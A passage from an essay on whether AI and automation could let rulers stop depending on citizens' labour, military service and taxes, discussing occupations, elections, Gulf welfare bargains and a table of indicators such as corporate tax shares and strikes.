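Even a perfectly loyal army might not be enough to govern with. In the discussion of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, one commenter argues that the hard part of an occupation is persuading people that the government is legitimate. An occupier who fails at this gets little from a modern economy, and robots are no better at it than soldiers.

The reply in the same discussion is that rulers may stop wanting the old kind of modern economy. If wealth came from mines, power stations and automated factories, a government would need to guard only those sites. The first commenter answers that no practical number of robots could protect them from a truly hostile population unless the government was willing to kill or expel the inhabitants. This has some historical support. Militants in the Niger Delta, using small boats and light weapons, cut Nigeria's oil output by roughly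 a quarter at times in the late 2000s, and the government eventually paid thousands of them to stop.

Another participant in the discussion identified the willingness to kill as the central issue, which seems right. Massacre has usually been a poor way to rule, partly because most governments have wanted people alive to pay taxes. A government that did not need the population's work would lose that reason for restraint. It might still hold back on moral grounds, or because its officials and neighbours objected, but those are weaker guarantees.

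### Votes that outlast the need

Where earlier forecasts were partly right, people kept their rights after the need that had helped to win them declined. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to survive AI too, but to matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones, and citizens might be unable to understand the result. Von Knebel expects the rich to tolerate democracy less, because they would have more to lose from redistribution in a very unequal economy and less to gain from educated workers.

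Pensioners are a counterexample to the idea that people lose political protection once they are no longer needed. Governments need neither their labour nor their military service, but in many rich democracies pensioners are among the best-protected groups, largely because they vote. Still, they live among working people who would object if the government cancelled elections, and who could strike in protest. Nobody has seen how well voting protects people when hardly any voters are needed for work or war.

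Drago and Laine look at Gulf monarchies such as Oman, whose rulers built welfare states under threat of revolt. They doubt that a similar bargain would work with AI, because rulers could go back on it, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and because surveillance and autonomous drones could remove the threat of revolt. They put more hope in democracies like Norway, which had strong institutions before it found oil.

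They also hope people will act while they still have leverage. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI, much as the American dockers did on automation. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so. If such measures spread and the forecast then fails, the forecasters can fairly claim that their warning helped, provided the measures came before the need for people had fallen and plausibly preserved that need.

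### Signs that dependence is falling

Each source of leverage has its own sign. The readings are for 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Source of leverage | What would show that rulers need it less | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Military service | An army holds a long front for months with almost no infantry | Not seen in Ukraine |
| Labour | Employment and pay fall for experienced workers in many trades while output grows, and strikes stop disrupting anything | In 2025, worse prospects for young Americans in exposed jobs and steady ones for experienced workers |
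| Taxes | Taxes on companies overtake taxes on wages and spending | Companies paid 11.5 per cent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022 |
| Staffing the state | A tax office, ministry or police force works normally through a mass strike or resignation | No known case |
| Obedience | A government ends a mass uprising with machines and only a handful of people | In Iran, security forces did the shooting |

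Drago and Laine's tax sign is the easiest to follow because governments publish the figures every year. It would also appear late, since companies can replace workers for some time before the tax figures change. Hiring of beginners should fall much earlier, but it also falls in ordinary recessions, so a fall that continues through a strong recovery would be better evidence.

Obedience is the hardest sign to read, because a government that can stop protests before they start leaves no protests to count. Spending is a partial substitute. A government that invests heavily in surveillance while cutting schools and health care, as Xu found Chinese counties did on a small scale, probably has less use for people's goodwill than before.

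None of these signs is enough to show that ordinary people have become politically dispensable unless they have also lost power. Norway's government gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, so it already depends less on taxpayers than most governments do, but Norwegians can still vote it out.
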